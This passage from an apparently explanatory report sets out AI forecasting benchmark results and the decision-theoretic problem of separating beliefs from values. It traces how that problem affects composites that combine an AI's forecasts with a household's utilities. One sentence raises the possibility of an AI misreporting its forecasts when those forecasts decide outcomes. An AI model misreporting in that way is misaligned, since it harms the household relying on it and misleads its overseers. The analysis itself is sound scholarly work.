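If the AI reports a flood probability of 0.35 when the right one is 0.25, the composite buys a policy worth 100 × 0.25 − 30 = −5, so the mistake costs the household 5. With e = 0.1 and R = 100, the bound is 20. When there are only two acts, a tighter bound is e times the range of the difference in value between them. Buying is worth either 70 more than not buying or 30 less, so the range is 100 and the bound is 10. A report just above 0.3 when the right probability is just above 0.2 would cost almost 10.

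The tighter bound is also unaffected by losses that neither act can prevent. If the household counted an uninsured flood as −500 instead of 0, R would rise to 500 and 2eR to 100, although nothing about the choice would have changed.

In a single decision, a worse forecast can lead to a better act. A report of 0.05 is further than 0.35 from the right probability of 0.25, but the composite would correctly decline the policy and lose nothing. Over many decisions, closer forecasts lead to smaller losses. If each policy pays 100 in a flood and the AI reports p when the right probability is q, the composite chooses wrongly only when the premium lies between 100p and 100q. With premiums spread evenly between 0 and 100, its average loss across all the policies is 50(p − q)², which is 0.5 for a report of 0.35, 2 for a report of 0.05 and about 3.1 for the household's 0.5.

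The squared error in that formula is also a forecaster's penalty under the Brier score. Dorst and colleagues prove more generally that a person totally trusts an expert if and only if she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The measures have to cover estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of events. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) proves the result directly for measures that combine the errors about all quantities into one score. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI can therefore start by checking how accurate it has been.

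### How accurate AI forecasters are

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for Grok 4.20, which forecast a year later. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, and the institute expected the models to catch up in November 2026.

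AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41). So were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not detect a difference, but they do not rule one out.

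Some of the benchmark's questions ask how data such as a share price, an economic statistic or a count of armed conflicts will change over time. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported scores on these market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

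Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the benchmark has to use statistical extrapolation to compare people and machines on different questions. The institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving both sides the same questions at the same time. Its spring 2026 tournament compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The tournament's questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. They covered politics, economics, health, technology, sport and much else, and all resolved within months. Wilson (2026),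 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the professionals since 2024, where 0 would mean equal performance:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). In the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on multiple-choice ones, though there were few questions of either type. The results also depend heavily on which bots are included. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer tournament, their score fell to −12.08.

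Another Metaculus competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, has hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026 and that other AIs came second and fifth.

### From public questions to a household's decisions

Most people are much worse than superforecasters at predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver, so someone who has to bet on the number should probably use the probability from one of the best AI systems. Total trust requires more, because it covers every quantity that matters to her decisions. It also depends on how the AI compares with her, not with superforecasters, and she may know things that no superforecaster knows, such as where the neighbour's new wall diverts water.

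Public questions can also come with a market price, whereas nobody trades on a private question such as whether a particular cellar will flood. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test had scored worse than that price by August 2026. None had reliably beaten it after correction for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Much of the accuracy on these questions may therefore come from the traders who set the price.

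When acts affect the state, a composite also needs a forecast of the state under each act. Benchmarks mostly test forecasts of what will happen, not of what would happen if someone did something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse on them. The experts consulted for the article thought that AIs had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters. None would say whether AIs were better than the average smart person, which is closer to what a household would want to know.

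An average accuracy score can hide the most expensive errors. Suppose a precaution costs 50 and prevents a loss of 10,000, and the right probability of that loss is 0.02. Taking the precaution then has an expected gain of 150. If the AI gives the loss a probability of 0.001, the composite declines the precaution because it calculates an expected loss of 40. This error adds less than 0.0004 to the AI's expected Brier penalty on that question, which is less than a fortieth of the 0.017 gap that once separated superforecasters from the best model.

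A person can trust the AI about the probability of every event and still expect to lose by letting it decide. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three states, to which a person assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. An act pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. She trusts the expert about the probability of every event, including the probability of one event given another. The expert might have any of three sets of probabilities, and all three make the act look worthwhile, so the expert will certainly take it. By her own probabilities, however, she expects to lose 0.26. Her trust in each of the expert's probabilities does not extend to its estimate of a payoff that depends on all of them.

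An AI also has little reason to misreport in a tournament, whereas in a composite its report decides what happens. Tournament questions resolve quickly, which makes them useful for scoring, but a household deciding whether to buy a home on low ground needs to know the chance of serious floods over the next thirty years. A forecast of that kind made in 2026 can't be scored until 2056.

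## Why choices do not show which part is belief and which is value

This report has so far given the household's utilities as +70 for having cover in a flood and −30 for paying for it in a dry year. An obvious way for a composite to learn them is from the household's past choices. Economists routinely infer what people want from what they buy, and the robot in an assistance game does much the same with the human's actions. But a household may buy flood insurance because it thinks a flood is likely, or because it thinks a flood is unlikely but would badly need the money if one came.

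*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two imaginary billionaires, April and Autumn, who used to fund malaria prevention. Both thought that research on making AI safe had a 0.001 percent chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. This made the research worth 100,000 lives on average, fewer than they could save from malaria. Both now fund the research instead. April now thinks it has a 10 percent chance of working. Autumn still thinks the chance is 0.001 percent, but new moral arguments have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now values the research at a billion lives, so they make the same grants. If both accepted an expert's estimate of 0.001 percent, April would go back to funding malaria prevention and Autumn would keep funding the research.

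An observer could try to tell April and Autumn apart by offering each a money bet, at 20 to 1, that the research will work. April should accept and Autumn should refuse, provided that money would be worth as much to Autumn if the research failed as if it worked. For Autumn to accept, money would have to be worth thousands of times more to her if the research worked, which is hard to believe. For a bet on floods, a much smaller difference would be enough.

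### Rescaling the household's utilities

The household expected +20 from buying the policy because it gave a flood a probability of 0.5 and valued a unit of money at one unit of utility in either state. Suppose instead that it gives a flood a probability of only 0.2, but values a unit of money at 2.5 units of utility in a flood and 0.625 otherwise. Such values are plausible, since people with a ruined kitchen have more urgent uses for money. A utility function that values the same outcome differently in different states is called state-dependent. The policy is now worth +175 in a flood and −18.75 otherwise, so buying it is worth 0.2 × 175 − 0.8 × 18.75 = 20, as before.

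The same thing can be done with any act and any number of states. Let P be the household's probabilities and U its utilities, and let Q be any other probability function that gives every state a probability above zero. In each state s, multiply the utilities by P(s)/Q(s). Then for every act a:

$$\sum_s Q(s) \left[ \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)} \, U(o(a,s)) \right] = \sum_s P(s) \, U(o(a,s))$$

Q(s) cancels, so every act keeps its expected utility and the choices stay the same. Baccelli gives this proof and notes that infinitely many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices. One of these pairs always gives all the states equal probability. The multipliers of 2.5 and 0.625 in the flood example are 0.5/0.2 and 0.5/0.8.

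We can't separate the household's beliefs from its values by watching it consider more insurance policies. It will accept any policy whose net gain in a flood is larger than its cost in a dry year. It may do so because it thinks the two are equally likely and values money equally in both, or because it thinks a flood is a quarter as likely as a dry year and values money four times as much in a flood.

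The two explanations lead a composite to different decisions when it replaces the household's probability with the AI's 0.2:

| | If the household believes 0.5 | If the household believes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of cover in a flood | +70 | +175 |
| Utility of cover in a dry year | −30 | −18.75 |
| Buying, by the household's own probability | +20 | +20 |
| Buying, by the AI's probability of 0.2 | −10 | +20 |
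| Composite's decision | Decline | Buy |

The composite's decision depends on the household's belief about floods, which the composite was supposed to discard. The household's choices show only that, when it considers this policy, a flood counts for 35 and a dry year for 15, a ratio of 7 to 3. If its own probability of a flood is q, the utility it gains from cover in a flood must be 7(1 − q)/(3q) times the utility it loses in a dry year. On the AI's forecast of 0.2, buying is right if the gain is more than four times the loss, which is true if q is below 7/19, or about 0.37. The less likely the household thought a flood was when it bought the policy, the more it must have valued the cover, and so the stronger the case for buying on the AI's forecast.

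### Savage's unique probabilities

Savage's theorem seems to rule this out. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms has exactly one probability function, and he gave a way to find it. To learn which of two events someone thinks is more likely, we offer her the same prize on either event and see which one she bets on. One of his axioms, P4, requires her choice to be the same whatever the prize.

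P4 does exclude some state-dependent utilities. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give an example based on life insurance. A woman's utility for a sum of money equals the amount if she is alive and its square root if she is dead. She can bet on an event with a probability of 1/20 in which she is alive, or on one with a probability of 1/3 in which she is dead. When the prize is 100, the bets are worth 100/20 = 5 and 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she picks the first. When the prize is 25, they are worth 1.25 and about 1.67, so she picks the second. Savage's test therefore gives contradictory results about which event she thinks is more likely, and her preferences violate P4.

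The contradiction appears because her death changes the utility of large sums proportionally more than that of small ones. If it multiplied the utility of every sum by the same number, changing the prize would make no difference and she would satisfy P4. The household is in this second case. Both explanations of its behaviour describe the same preferences, so those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms under both explanations or neither.

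Savage's uniqueness result holds only among representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this restriction a convention that the axioms do not imply. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990, with an example about currencies, that the convention also leaves open what counts as the same outcome.

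In a version of their example, the pound will be worth either one dollar or two dollars next year. Someone is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if it is worth one and winning 100 dollars if it is worth two. If we assume that a dollar has the same value to her in both states, and that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, she gives each state a probability of 1/2. She is also indifferent between winning 200 pounds in the low state and 100 pounds in the high state, because both prizes are worth 200 dollars. If we assume instead that a pound has the same value to her in both states, she gives the low state a probability of only 1/3. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because we assumed a constant value for a different currency.

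Either currency can be used. Setting the prizes in food and rent, which are what the bettor wants the money for, wouldn't show that one currency is better. A week's rent may also be worth more to her in one state than in the other, and we can't tell from her bets whether it is.

Savage's derivation also requires acts that no one could be offered. *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) objects that the derivation assumes every outcome has a "constant act", which produces that outcome in every state, although his postulates don't include this assumption. If one outcome is staying dry in an uninsured house, there must be an act that keeps the house dry even in the state where it floods.

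Comparing a bet on a flood with a bet on a coin toss still relies on the convention. Suppose the household is indifferent between winning 100 if there is a flood and winning 100 if a fair coin lands heads. It may give a flood a probability of 0.5 and value the winnings equally with or without a flood, or it may give a flood a probability of 0.2 and have the rescaled utilities. In the second case, the bet on a flood is worth 0.2 × 250 = 50, and the bet on heads is worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 62.5) = 50. The comparison can't distinguish these cases because the value of the winnings can depend on whether there is a flood, even if it doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

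### Probability and desirability in Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's theory does not need constant acts. It assigns probability and utility, which Jeffrey called desirability, to propositions such as "the cellar floods" or "we buy insurance". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on whether she drowns. In the version of the theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatised, every proposition divides further in this way, so there is no final outcome whose desirability is independent of beliefs.

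Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, also restates a theorem about how far preferences determine the two functions. Broome simplifies it by setting the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0. If P and V are probabilities and desirabilities that represent someone's preferences, then so are:

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(1 + cV(A)), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{aV(A)}{1 + cV(A)}$$

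Here a is any positive number, and c is any number for which 1 + cV(A) is positive for every proposition A. If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and the desirabilities only change scale. If c is positive, every proposition that is better than average becomes more probable, every one that is worse than average becomes less probable, and the desirabilities change to compensate.

The order of the desirabilities stays fixed, and so do all preferences. A proposition with a desirability of exactly 0, which is the average, also keeps its probability, but the probability of any better or worse proposition can change. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that preferences don't even determine which of two propositions is more probable.

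An example in Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* has a traveller at a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (+0.5). She gives each combination of world and path a probability of 1/4. With a = 1 and c = −0.5, the formula gives:

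| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | +1 | 0.125 | +2 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.40 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.1875 | +0.67 |

The desirability of going left rises from 0.25 to 0.29, and that of going right rises from −0.25 to −0.22, so she still goes left. But under the new probabilities, her choice of path is evidence about which world she is in. Right World has a probability of 0.71 if she goes left and 0.33 if she goes right. Going left also becomes evidence of Right World in Demski's own calculation. Commenters on the post found this baffling, and Demski agreed that it was peculiar but said that it follows from the axioms.

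Demski draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its desirability, so the slope equals the desirability. Rotating the whole diagram changes every slope but keeps the slopes in the same order, as long as no arrow passes the vertical. On this view, only the combination of probability and utility has a definite meaning. Demski calls the operation Jeffrey-Bolker rotation and credits Vladimir Nesov with a similar observation in 2009 and Scott Garrabrant with the geometry.

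The rotation can change the choice of a composite that uses the traveller's desirabilities. Suppose the AI gives Left World a probability of 0.3, whichever path she takes. With the original desirabilities, going left is worth 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 and going right is worth +0.05, so the composite goes right. With the transformed desirabilities, going left is worth 0.32 and going right is worth about 0.27, so it goes left.

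The transformation is more restricted than rescaling. In Savage's framework, an observer can choose a separate multiplier for each state, but in Jeffrey's theory a single number, c, fixes all the changes in probability. Jeffrey's theory uses the traveller's attitude to Left World itself, while her bets in Savage's framework don't show whether she would like Left World to be the real one. According to Broome, c has to be 0 if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because any other value would make some probability negative. He finds it unclear, though, what a person's preferences would have to be like for desirabilities to be unlimited. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions another way to make the probabilities unique, which is to add information about beliefs to the information about preferences. The added information is the person's own judgments about which propositions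 are more probable.

### Whether new evidence separates them

An observer could perhaps separate beliefs from values by watching how the household reacts to news, because evidence should change the beliefs but not the value of cover in a flood.

Take a seasonal forecast that predicts a wet winter in 60 percent of years with a flood and 20 percent of years without one, and a dry winter in 20 percent of years with a flood and 60 percent of years without one. Whatever the household believed beforehand, Bayes' theorem says that a wet forecast should triple its odds of a flood and a dry forecast should divide them by three. The results are:

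| | If the household believed 0.5 | If the household believed 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood after a wet forecast | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Value of buying after a wet forecast | +45 | +64.3 |
| Probability of a flood after a dry forecast | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Value of buying after a dry forecast | −5 | −3.8 |

In both columns the household buys after a wet forecast and declines after a dry one. The amounts differ, but nobody can observe them, and the same goes for every other policy. If e is the evidence, and P and Q agree on how likely e is in each state, then:

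$$Q(s \mid e) \, \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)} = \frac{P(e)}{Q(e)} \, P(s \mid e)$$

The left-hand side is the multiplier on the household's original utility in state s when an observer assumes Q. The right-hand side is the multiplier under P, times P(e)/Q(e), which is the same for every state and act. After a wet forecast, P(e)/Q(e) is 0.4/0.28, or about 1.43, which is the ratio of 64.3 to 45. Multiplying all expected utilities by the same positive number does not change their order, so the choices still match. The same argument applies to each further piece of evidence. Karni and Schmeidler reach the same conclusion, that different priors lead to different posteriors but identical preferences after updating.

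One objection, made in a comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, is that someone who changed their probabilities and values together in this way would handle evidence badly. Suppose a founder thinks her start-up has a 10 percent chance of making 9 billion dollars, but finds it more comforting to think of it as a 90 percent chance of making 1 billion. She then gets news that is twice as likely if the start-up will succeed as if it will fail. Her true probability rises from 10 to 18 percent, and the start-up's expected value rises from 0.9 to 1.64 billion dollars. Her comforting probability rises only from 90 to 95 percent, so she values the start-up at 0.95 billion, and she could reach the correct value only with an impossible probability of 164 percent.

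But the founder has rescaled only the prize, and she also has to rescale what she would get by giving up the start-up. Suppose she could sell it now for 1 billion. Under the comforting probabilities, that billion must be worth 1/9 if the start-up would have succeeded and 9 if it would have failed. Before the news, selling is then worth 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1, more than the start-up's 0.9. After the news, selling is worth 0.58 and the start-up 0.95, so she keeps it, as she should. The comment is right that people who adjust one probability and forget the rest will make mistakes, but it does not give an observer a way to detect someone who has adjusted everything.

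If a long record showed that the household's street had flooded in 200 of the last 1,000 years, one would expect the household to put the chance of a flood next year close to 0.2, whatever it believed before seeing the record. If it still bought the policy, an observer would naturally conclude that it values the cover more than +70 and −30 suggest. But this assumes that the household accepts the record as a guide to next year. A household that has seen the neighbour's new wall send water towards its door might still believe the chance is 0.5. Even with the record, the observer cannot tell whether the purchase reflects a higher belief or a higher value without already knowing something about how the household forms its beliefs.

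### Predicting a person and replacing her beliefs

The split between belief and value doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what the household will buy. An insurer can assume that money has the same value in every state, infer a probability of 0.5, and forecast purchases perfectly even if the household believes 0.2. Tsakas (2022) reports in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that some early theorists concluded there was no real problem. They treated state-independent utility as a convenient way to write down preferences and saw no need to know what anyone actually believed.

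Tsakas replies that people often want someone's beliefs for other purposes. An investor may ask a property expert where house prices are going to guide her own investment, not to learn whether the expert will buy a house. In his main example, a woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she would pay up to 25 for a ticket that pays 100 if he recovers, because 0.1 × 3 × 75 = 0.9 × 25. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets alone would think she gave him a 25 percent chance. The example is adapted from one in Savage's correspondence with the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which Savage called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

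A composite faces the reverse of the investor's problem, because it wants the household's values without its beliefs. If an observer infers utilities by assuming that the household believes Q when it really believes P, the composite values each act at:

$$\sum_s P_{AI}(s) \, \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)} \, U(o(a,s))$$

The error disappears when Q equals P. When Q equals P_AI, the AI's probabilities cancel and the composite does what the household would have done alone. A robot that assumes the human shares its own beliefs, as in the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, sets Q equal to P_AI. If it gives a flood a probability of 0.2 and sees the household buy every policy that pays out more than it costs, it will conclude that money is worth four times as much to the household in a flood as without one, and it will go on buying the same policies. If the household actually bought them because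 it mistakenly believed the probability was 0.5, the robot has built that mistake into its estimate of the household's values.

The copied mistake can also remain after the forecast that produced it has changed. Suppose new flood defences reduce the AI's probability to 0.1. With the mistaken utilities of +175 and −18.75, buying is still worth about +0.6, so the composite buys the policy even if the new forecast is perfect. With the household's real utilities of +70 and −30, buying would be worth −20, so the household should refuse it.

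Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, found similar harm in a model of employment contracts. A principal, such as an employer, designs a contract to get an agent to act in the principal's interest. If the principal relies on probabilities and utilities that fit the agent's preferences but are not the agent's real ones, the contract may lead the agent to act against that interest.

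When the belief supplier is a market, as in futarchy, its probabilities may also reflect values. Suppose everyone thinks the chance of a flood is 0.25, but money is worth twice as much to them in a flood. A contract that pays 1 in a flood will then trade at 0.4, because at that price a buyer's expected gain, 0.25 × 2 × 0.6, equals the expected loss, 0.75 × 0.4. A composite that treated that price as a probability would buy the household's policy because it appeared to be worth +10, when it is really worth −5. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* explains that professional traders often deliberately price assets as if losses were more likely than they are, because this simplifies the mathematics of risk aversion.

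An observer therefore cannot learn the household's real utilities from its purchases alone. Baccelli (2015) argues in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that a full solution has to use preferences that choices do not reveal, such as how the household would compare being insured in a flood with being insured in a dry year. No insurer can offer it that choice, because which of the two it gets depends on the weather.

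## Ways to measure beliefs and values separately

If purchases can't show how the household compares being insured in a flood with being insured in a dry year, someone could ask the household. Decision theorists have also proposed supplementing the evidence from choices with imaginary lotteries, efforts to prevent a flood, or forecasts. Each method replaces the assumption that money has the same value in every state with another that may be easier to defend.

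### Lotteries with a stated chance of a flood

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) uses two sets of preferences. One is the person's ordinary preferences between acts, which depend on her own beliefs. The other is her preferences between lotteries that specify the probability of each state. For example, a lottery might give a football fan a 15 percent chance of watching a match from the stadium in the rain and an 85 percent chance of watching it there in fine weather. Because the lottery specifies the chance of rain, her own belief about the weather doesn't affect her preference. Her preferences between such lotteries reveal u(x, s), the utility of outcome x in state s. Her ordinary choices reveal only the product p(s)u(x, s), so dividing that product by u(x, s) gives p(s), the probability she assigns to state s.

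A questioner could start from a policy that the household is indifferent about in real life, such as one with a net gain of 50 in a flood and a cost of 50 in a dry year, and then ask what stated chance of a flood would also leave the household indifferent. If the household believes the chance of a flood is 0.5 and values money equally in both states, the answer is 0.5. If it believes the chance is 0.2 and values money four times as much in a flood, the answer is 0.2, because 0.2 × 4 × 50 = 0.8 × 50.

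This shortcut works only if the household would want the same things whatever probability the questioner stated. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) compares two versions of the method. A 1983 version by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind uses a single stated probability, chosen arbitrarily, and doesn't guarantee a unique belief. Karni and Schmeidler's version does, because the person also compares lotteries that give the states different probabilities, and one utility function has to fit all her answers. Karni and Mongin add that this second version can give different probabilities from the standard method, even when a person's choices are consistent with money having the same value in every state, as the household's are. They consider the second version's probabilities the better representation of her beliefs.

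The extra comparisons are hard to make. The fan has to say whether she would rather be in the stadium in the rain or at home on a sunny day, and Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing that choice. Baccelli calls such comparisons "impossible choices" because a person acts on one set of beliefs and never chooses between two conflicting sets. But a composite may need the answers. The household's table of utilities measures each column from its own baseline, which is enough for choosing a policy, but a composite deciding whether to build a flood barrier would also need to know how much worse a flood is than a dry year.

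An AI could easily put these questions to a household in conversation. It could give some of them real consequences by promising that, once an official forecast arrived, it would buy or decline a policy according to the household's answer. But a household that has seen the neighbour's wall may not believe the official forecast, and nobody can check whether someone who believes the probability is 0.5 has set that belief aside when asked to imagine it is 0.1.

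### People who can change the chance of a flood

Karni and Schmeidler defend their lotteries by pointing out that people sometimes choose between probabilities. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her chances of survival. The economist Jacques Drèze built a theory on such cases in 1961. In it, a person has some influence over which state occurs and uses it to get the most out of whatever bet she holds, but the observer sees only her choices of bet.

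Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.1 if the household clears its drains and 0.2 if it neglects them, and that clearing them costs nothing. The household neglects them only if it holds a bet that makes a flood profitable. An observer can use lotteries between bets to measure how much weight the household gives to extra money in a flood and in a dry year. When the household neglects the drains instead of clearing them, extra money counts twice as much in a flood and only 8/9 as much in a dry year. The value of money in each state hasn't changed, so the chance of a flood must have doubled and the chance of a dry year must have fallen to 8/9 of what it was. If the chance of a flood is p with clear drains, then 1 − 2p = (8/9)(1 − p), which gives p = 0.1.

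*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that this can fail even if the person influences the probability of every state. In a flood version of the paper's counterexample, the possible states are no flood, a flooded cellar and a flooded ground floor. The household can change the overall chance of a flood, but it considers the two kinds of flood equally likely whatever it does. It would make the same choices if it considered the ground floor three times as likely to flood as the cellar, and its utilities were twice as large for a flooded cellar and two-thirds as large for a flooded ground floor. An observer can recover the household's beliefs only if the household can bring about as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states.

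Baccelli also objects that the method recovers what a person believes about the state given her own efforts, so the 0.1 already includes the household's opinion of how well clearing the drains works. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes the person's actions part of the data, and identifies from her choices the bets that leave her equally well off whatever happens. An AI with access to the accounts might see what the household spends on its drains, but it would still have to offer bets on floods to people who can help cause them, a risk insurers try hard to avoid. The method also can't measure beliefs about rainfall, which the household can't influence.

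### Forecasts from someone with a stake

The simplest method is to ask the household how likely it thinks a flood is. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, argues that a person's true probability makes sense only as something basic that she reveals in words. But the household may have a reason to lie. If it knows that the AI's forecast is 0.2 and wants its own way, it can claim to believe 0.2 too. The composite will then infer utilities that lead to the same choice the household would have made alone.

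Paying for the forecast under a proper scoring rule gives a disinterested forecaster a reason to be honest. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler warned in 1988 that it does not do this for someone with a stake in the event. Suppose the household believes the chance of a flood is q, and money is worth k times as much to it in a flood. If it reports r and its penalty is the Brier score, its expected loss of utility is qk(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is smallest when

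$$r = \frac{qk}{qk + 1 - q}$$

If the household thinks a flood has probability q = 0.2, and a small sum is worth k = 4 times as much to it after a flood, it reports 0.5. A household whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would have this k if a flood reduced its wealth from 400 to 100, even if it had no unusual feelings about floods. A scored forecast is a bet, so it can't separate two explanations that predict the same choice for every bet.

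An extreme stake can hide a belief entirely. Baccelli describes a political expert who expects a candidate to win but considers his election such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She has nothing to lose by forecasting that he has no chance. Hypothetical lotteries can't recover her belief either. The theorem in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a later version of Karni and Schmeidler's, guarantees unique probabilities only among the states in which the person prefers some prizes to others.

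Some experimenters reward forecasters with chances of winning a fixed prize instead of with money. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found evidence that this makes people behave as if their utility were linear, which keeps their attitude to risk from distorting their reports. But the prize can be worth more in one state than in another. For the household with logarithmic utility, a prize of 100 is worth about 3.1 times as much after a flood, so it would report a flood probability of about 0.44 instead of 0.2.

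One extra question can reveal the direction of the error. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) proposes a method in which the experimenter can change the chance of the event in a known direction, for example by clearing the drains in the household's street. After the household has made its forecast, the experimenter offers it a choice of two coin tosses. In the risky option, heads brings both the prize and clear drains, and tails brings neither. In the hedging option, heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only clear drains.

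The household has an even chance of each benefit in both options, so its choice depends only on whether it would rather have the prize with clear drains or without them. If money is worth more to it in a flood, it prefers the prize when a flood is more likely, so it chooses the hedging option. The experimenter can then conclude that it overstated the chance of a flood. Tsakas's example uses a donation to a political campaign to test whether partisans exaggerate their side's chances. The choice doesn't show how large the exaggeration is, but if the person is indifferent between the options, her original forecast was honest.

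### Asking about a proxy

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) recovers the belief itself by asking about something else. His example is again the woman whose husband is paralysed. Doctors enter the husband in a drug trial, and she knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. A researcher asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and if he does not. She answers 0.8 and 0.4.

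Since the overall chance of the drug is 0.5, her probability x that he recovers must satisfy

$$0.8x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.5$$

which gives x = 0.25. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.1. The placebo has no effect, so this is also the probability she would give his recovery if there were no trial.

Tsakas's central condition is that the person must have no stake in the proxy once the state is fixed. If the woman's husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether he took the drug, so she has no reason to distort her answer. The condition would fail if the drug had serious side effects. She must also accept the stated chance of his getting the drug, and at least one outcome of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. The proxy must also be related to the state. With two states, this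 means her two answers must differ. With more, the proxy needs at least as many outcomes as there are states, and her conditional probabilities must be linearly independent.

Her belief can then be used to work out her values. Suppose she is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs 10,000 and pays out 100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. An economist who assumed that money was worth the same to her whether or not he recovered would conclude that she gave him a 90 percent chance of recovery. Since she gives him only a 10 percent chance, money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

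An AI could try this with the household. Tsakas suggests another proxy, a prediction that is equally likely to come from an expert or a charlatan. The household would be asked how likely it is that a given flood prediction came from a hydrologist, first supposing that a flood follows and then supposing that none does. The AI could score both answers after the event, but it would have to arrange the random choice of predictor honestly.

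But small errors in the answers can matter. If the woman said 0.45 instead of 0.4, the calculation would put her belief at about 0.06 instead of 0.1. She also has to reason correctly about conditional probabilities. Tsakas says the method can allow for people who don't update by Bayes' theorem, but the researcher then needs further data on how they do update.

### When behaviour includes mistakes

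The methods so far assume that people choose what they want, given their beliefs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) drops this assumption. It divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Any reward function can then explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. When we rescaled the household's utilities, it still preferred having insurance in a flood to not having it. Once mistakes are possible, the household may want to be uninsured and be consistently bad at getting what it wants.

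One might hope to rule this out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and prove that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any can be. A program that reproduces the household's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become one of these:

- The household wants to do exactly what it does, and succeeds.
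- The household wants the opposite, and always fails.
- The household wants nothing, and acts this way anyway.

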